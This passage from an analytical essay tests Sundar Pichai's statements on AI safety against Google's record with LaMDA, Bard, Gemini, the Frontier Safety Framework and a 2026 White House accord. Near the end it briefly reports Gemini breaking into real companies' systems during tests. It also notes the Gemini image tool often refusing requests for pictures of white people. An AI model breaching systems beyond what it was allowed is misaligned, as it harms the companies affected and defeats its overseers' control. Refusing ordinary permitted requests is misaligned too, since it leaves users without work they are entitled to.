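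His word "self-modulating" raises a further difficulty. A thermostat is self-modulating, but it holds a room at whatever temperature someone has set. If worry drives safety work, the work will slacken as the worry fades, and the risk will settle at a level people are willing to tolerate, which need not be low. Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both run companies that build AI, yet Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

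Pichai's argument is therefore strongest for dangers that grow slowly and in plain view, such as deepfakes or a run of worsening accidents. Fridman had asked about something much closer to a sudden and irreversible loss of control, where the argument is weakest. The argument depends heavily on the phrase "at some point", but Pichai did not say what would ensure that this point comes early enough.

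### "No company is going to be immune"

In his next widely reported warning, in November 2025, Pichai told the BBC that "no company is going to be immune, including us". He was not talking about extinction, but Inside Telecom's *Google CEO Believes 'Nobody Is Safe' from AI Doom Theory, Tells BBC* presented this as a warning about the existential dangers of advanced AI, delivered at an economic forum.

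The BBC's own report, *Google boss warns 'no company is going to be immune'*, shows that he was answering a question about whether Google could escape the effects if the AI investment bubble burst. Pichai saw "elements of irrationality" in the boom and compared it to the early internet, which attracted too much investment but still proved profound. CTV News also reported that the remark was about the bubble. Inside Telecom even quoted the bubble question further down its own article. The BBC's report does include some dangers from AI itself. Pichai spoke of "societal disruptions", said that some jobs would change, and called AI's energy needs "immense".

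### The White House accord

In late September 2026 Pichai went to the White House to sign a voluntary accord on superintelligence. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), six companies signed it. They promised internal risk reviews, outside evaluators and independent scrutiny by their boards. IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026) notes that the accord creates no legally enforceable standards and no regulator. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding" and "all self-regulating", and said he was considering a committee of about ten people to monitor the industry.

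Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential". He said AI had extraordinary benefits, that "we have to make sure we are addressing the risks", and that the president had asked the industry to step up. He compared the new processes to large corporations' financial controls. That comparison weakens the case for a voluntary accord, because financial controls are backed by law, and an American executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. Auditors also know how to recognize false accounts, but there is no agreed method for certifying that a superintelligent system will stay under human control.

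The accord lends some support to his argument about collective response. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting. These fierce rivals accepted common commitments at a time of public alarm, and the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force. But all six companies are American, and Pichai had told the *Hard Fork* hosts that nobody can achieve AI safety unilaterally. The companies had also returned to the self-regulation he defended in 2018, now with outside evaluators.

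The calls that year to slow AI development also came up at the White House. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the idea that safety has to slow progress. Amodei said how to address the risks was "still under discussion". In the remarks IANS quoted, Pichai spoke about managing the risks and did not take a side on slowing down.

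## Did Google's releases of Bard and Gemini match his words?

Pichai announced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023) and promised that Google would be "bold with innovation and responsible in our approach". He was more specific on *Hard Fork* the next month, saying Google would ship products but "there will be times when we will hold back things". Both statements were about how Google would behave, so its releases are a fair test of them.

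### The chatbot Google kept back

Google had a conversational model years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer, started it as a side project around 2018 and called it Meena. His team wanted to give outsiders at least limited access. Google's leaders refused, saying it did not meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on Google's chatbot work, in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, then joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA.

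In May 2021 Pichai showed LaMDA at Google's annual conference in two recorded conversations, in which it played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane. De Freitas and Shazeer wanted Google to release it to the public. Pichai personally asked them to stay at Google but would not promise a release, and they left late that year to start their own chatbot company. Google lost both time and talented staff by being cautious.

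It is harder to establish why Google was cautious. When Kevin Roose asked Pichai in 2023 how much safety had delayed Google's chatbot and how much the state of the product had, he answered, "It's tough to say." He then discussed the engineering that makes a product succeed, without mentioning safety again in that answer. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as saying in autumn 2025 that Google would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" but that it "still had a lot of issues". In April 2026 he told the podcast Cheeky Pint that the version of LaMDA he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". In 2022 the company had offered only a constrained version, in the AI Test Kitchen app.

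Pichai's explanation became more flattering to Google over the years, and the version he gave closest to the events was the vaguest. Still, Nemade's account supports the later versions, and Nemade had no obvious reason to make Google's leaders look careful.

Other accounts attribute Google's caution to concerns about money and reputation. Current and former employees said in the Fox Business report that executives feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur. That month, Grant and Metz explained in *The New York Times* that a chatbot that answers in plain sentences gives people less reason to click on advertisements, which brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue.

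Before ChatGPT, Google had no need to choose between safety and profit, because keeping LaMDA private served both. Its restraint in those years is therefore weak evidence of which it would put first once a rival made waiting less profitable.

### The code red

Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Grant and Metz reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". A memo and an audio recording they obtained showed that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to the threat from ChatGPT. Google had reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products. In January the *Times* reported, in an article carried by Deccan Herald, that Pichai himself had declared the code red.

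On *Hard Fork*, Pichai said, "I did not issue a code red," though he acknowledged that other people had probably sent emails saying there was one. He also said he was asking teams "to move with urgency", which was most of what the newspapers had meant by "code red".

The *Times*'s January report described a slide presentation in which Google set different standards for different products. For a planned demonstration of search with chatbot features, the priorities were accurate facts, safety and getting rid of misinformation. For other products, Google would accept a lower bar and try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. Some distinction is sensible, since a tool for designing phone wallpaper needs less checking than a search engine. But Google was planning to unveil more than 20 products that year, and its slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust, which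 are mostly legal risks to the company, as the technology's primary risks.

Google had also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing potential harms, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted. When Casey Newton asked about it, Pichai did not deny that it existed, but said that large companies create bottlenecks and that Google was trying to be efficient. He said its commitment to privacy, safety and responsible AI was "going to be unwavering". A shorter review could well be consistent with that commitment if it mostly cuts administrative delay. His assurance is less reassuring if reviewers find a serious problem and the launch goes ahead, as some employees said happened with Bard.

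### Bard

Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Only selected testers could try Bard until 21 March, when Google began letting the public in the United States and Britain sign up. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Google defended the release by calling Bard "an experiment". It admitted that Bard could state false information confidently, and gave an example in which Bard got the scientific name of a houseplant wrong. Google also capped the length of conversations to keep them on topic.

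Pichai defended Bard more fully on *Hard Fork*, saying Google had deliberately used a lightweight version of LaMDA, one of its smaller models. He compared it to a "souped-up Civic" racing against more powerful cars. He did not want to release a stronger model "before we can fully make sure we can handle it well", so Google would first learn from what users typed and build better protections. When Scott Pelley of *60 Minutes* asked whether Bard was safe for society, Pichai said he thought so, given that Google had launched it "as an experiment in a limited way". He was holding back versions that could reason, plan and connect to internet search, according to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*.

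In his February announcement, however, Pichai gave a different reason for using a small model. He said it needed "significantly less computing power" and so could serve more users and bring in more feedback. Google would therefore have had reason to start small even without safety concerns.

He also told Roose and Newton that Google would upgrade Bard to more capable models, from a family called PaLM, "pretty soon, maybe as this goes live". Bard had then been public for little more than a week. Later in the interview he said that Google had not yet connected Bard to its most capable models and would do so "deliberately". Strictly, the two statements are compatible, because a more capable model need not be the most capable one, and Google may have tested PaLM for months beforehand. But he had justified starting with a small model by saying that Google needed to learn from the public first,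 and a week or so is very little time to collect evidence, understand it and build protections.

Some Google employees who tested Bard before its release were alarmed by it. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprinted Bloomberg investigation, drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third that its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February an employee posted a note to an internal group that began "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", and nearly 7,000 people viewed it.

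The most serious allegation, from people familiar with the matter, is that Jen Gennai overruled a formal risk evaluation of Bard. Members of the team she led, which applied Google's AI Principles, submitted the evaluation in March and found that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. *The New York Times*, as quoted by Apicciano in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*, also reported that two reviewers had tried to stop a chatbot launch that month because they believed the chatbot made "inaccurate and dangerous statements". The two accounts probably describe the same dispute.

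Gennai answered that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided to proceed with a limited experimental launch that had stronger guardrails and disclaimers. A Google spokesperson said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that applied its principles.

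Gennai's reply answers the charge that one manager buried a warning, but it makes the broader complaint more credible. Google's senior leaders had an analysis of the risks and went ahead. They may have been right to, since some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its rivals, and a chatbot's false advice about scuba diving endangers only people who believe it. But Google also relied heavily on the word "experiment". According to employees, its leaders had decided the previous December that the public might forgive the faults of products with that label. Gennai had also told staff that a product might launch with a score of 80 or 85% on fairness but would still need 100% on child safety.

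### Gemini

The start of Google's next big release, Gemini, fits Pichai's description much better. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) announced the new family of models in *Introducing Gemini* on 6 December 2023. Google released a version in Bard the same day, in English, in more than 170 countries and territories, according to Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*. But it held back the strongest model, Gemini Ultra, saying it was still completing "extensive trust and safety checks" and planned to give select groups access first. In his post, quoted by Fortune (2023), Pichai again described the work as bold and responsible.

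In February 2024 Google renamed the Bard chatbot Gemini, and within weeks it apologised and stopped Gemini from making images of people. Users asking for historical pictures had received Black American Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. The tool had also often refused requests for pictures of white people, as MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024) reports.

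On 27 February Pichai wrote to staff that some of Gemini's responses had offended users and shown bias. "That's completely unacceptable and we got it wrong," he said in the memo, which Semafor published and Google confirmed. The measures he promised included structural changes and better launch processes, according to The Decoder's *Google boss Pichai calls history-distorting AI images "completely unacceptable"*.

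Unlike Bard's failure, this one arose from an attempt to prevent bias. Google said it had designed Gemini to show a wide range of people, presumably because earlier image generators had tended to show professionals as white. But its staff failed to check what this correction did to a picture of the Founding Fathers. That was hardly an obscure case, and Google could have found the problem without millions of users, which weakens Pichai's argument that Google must release a product to learn what is wrong with it.

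Google's record in search is harder to reconcile with his words. He had told Roose and Newton that people use Google's search engine because they trust it to get information right, and that Google would work hard to keep that trust. Goldman recalls that when Google later put AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, some told users to eat glue and rocks.

### Rules for the strongest models

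None of these failures came close to the catastrophe Roose and Lex Fridman had asked about. Google's rules for that kind of danger are in the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind published in May 2024. The framework defined "critical capability levels" at which a model without extra protections could help cause severe harm, for example by giving serious help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological attack. Google DeepMind said it would test models regularly to notice when one was approaching such a level. If a model got there before the protections were ready, it said it would pause further development or release, or take other steps to contain the danger.

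On paper, this commits Google to something like the pause that Pichai was unwilling to promise in 2023, though only for a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous. The laboratory qualified the commitment in a revised version in February 2025, writing that some protections do society little good unless other developers adopt them too, and that its own adoption might depend on what the others did.

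Outsiders can judge whether Google follows such rules only if it publishes its test results. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, which reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. It published a short model card in mid-April and added detail later that month. In August *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the transparency commitments it made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including some by outside testers.

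Google may have run its tests on time even though the report was late, and nobody has shown that it skipped any. But people were already using the model before the report came out. Two years after Bard, Google was again using the experimental label to explain why a public product had not met its standard for finished products.

On 4 February 2025 Google also removed from its AI Principles the 2018 list of uses it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. To explain the change, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote on Google's blog that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. The new principles still call for human oversight and respect for international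 law and human rights.

Pichai said at Davos in 2018 that countries "have to agree to demilitarize AI", but no such agreement existed when Google dropped its own ban on weapons work. There is still a serious case for dropping the ban, because a democracy may need AI to defend itself, and a company that refuses all weapons work leaves it to others who may be less careful.

In September 2026 Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*. Releasing a model in stages does not protect against this kind of harm, because it can happen before any release.

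### Policy, competition or a race he could not leave

On the most generous reading, Google did what Pichai said it would do. It started with a small model, limited access and conversation length, and later held back Gemini Ultra for checks. It may also have cancelled or delayed many products that the public never heard of, which would be the best evidence in his favour, but only Google could supply it. However, the stages became shorter as the models became stronger. In November 2025 Google put Gemini 3 into much of its product range, which has billions of users, on the day of its release, and called it its fastest deployment into search yet, according to Goldman. Pichai could fairly say that by then Google knew far better how to test a language model, but he had said in 2023 that more capable models would need more care before release. The public has little way to tell whether launches became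 quicker because testing had improved or because Google had become less patient.

A harsher reading is that competition led Google to lower its standards for releasing products. The best evidence is that Bard ran on LaMDA, the same technology that Google had kept from the public. Google had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, but the market had changed far more abruptly. The company came close to acknowledging this in the Fox Business report, where it said that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that because there was now a lot of excitement it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. To say that competition overrode caution is probably too strong, because Google still required a score of 100% on child safety and delayed Gemini Ultra. How far its standards fell is uncertain, because Google has not published the reviewers' evaluation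 of Bard, and Bloomberg's 18 sources may have been unhappier than their colleagues. Gennai did not name the senior leaders who approved the launch, so it isn't clear whether Pichai was among them or knew of the reviewers' objections.

Pichai's own account is closer to a third reading, that he was cautious but could not slow down alone. He told Newton that he felt "some whiplash" from hearing people demand both speed and restraint. On this view, Google had already held back LaMDA and had lost two leading researchers and then its lead, while OpenAI released a chatbot to the public anyway. The 2025 condition in the Frontier Safety Framework follows the same reasoning.

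This helps explain why Google kept training stronger models, since one company's pause may only change who builds them, but it doesn't explain the Bard launch well. Bad advice about landing a plane harms the people who follow it, and Google could have kept Bard from giving such advice by waiting, whatever OpenAI did. Google would have lost some users and perhaps some of its reputation for leading the field, but at the time it still handled about 90% of the world's internet searches. Pichai could have delayed Bard without other companies doing the same, as Google had done with LaMDA for two years.
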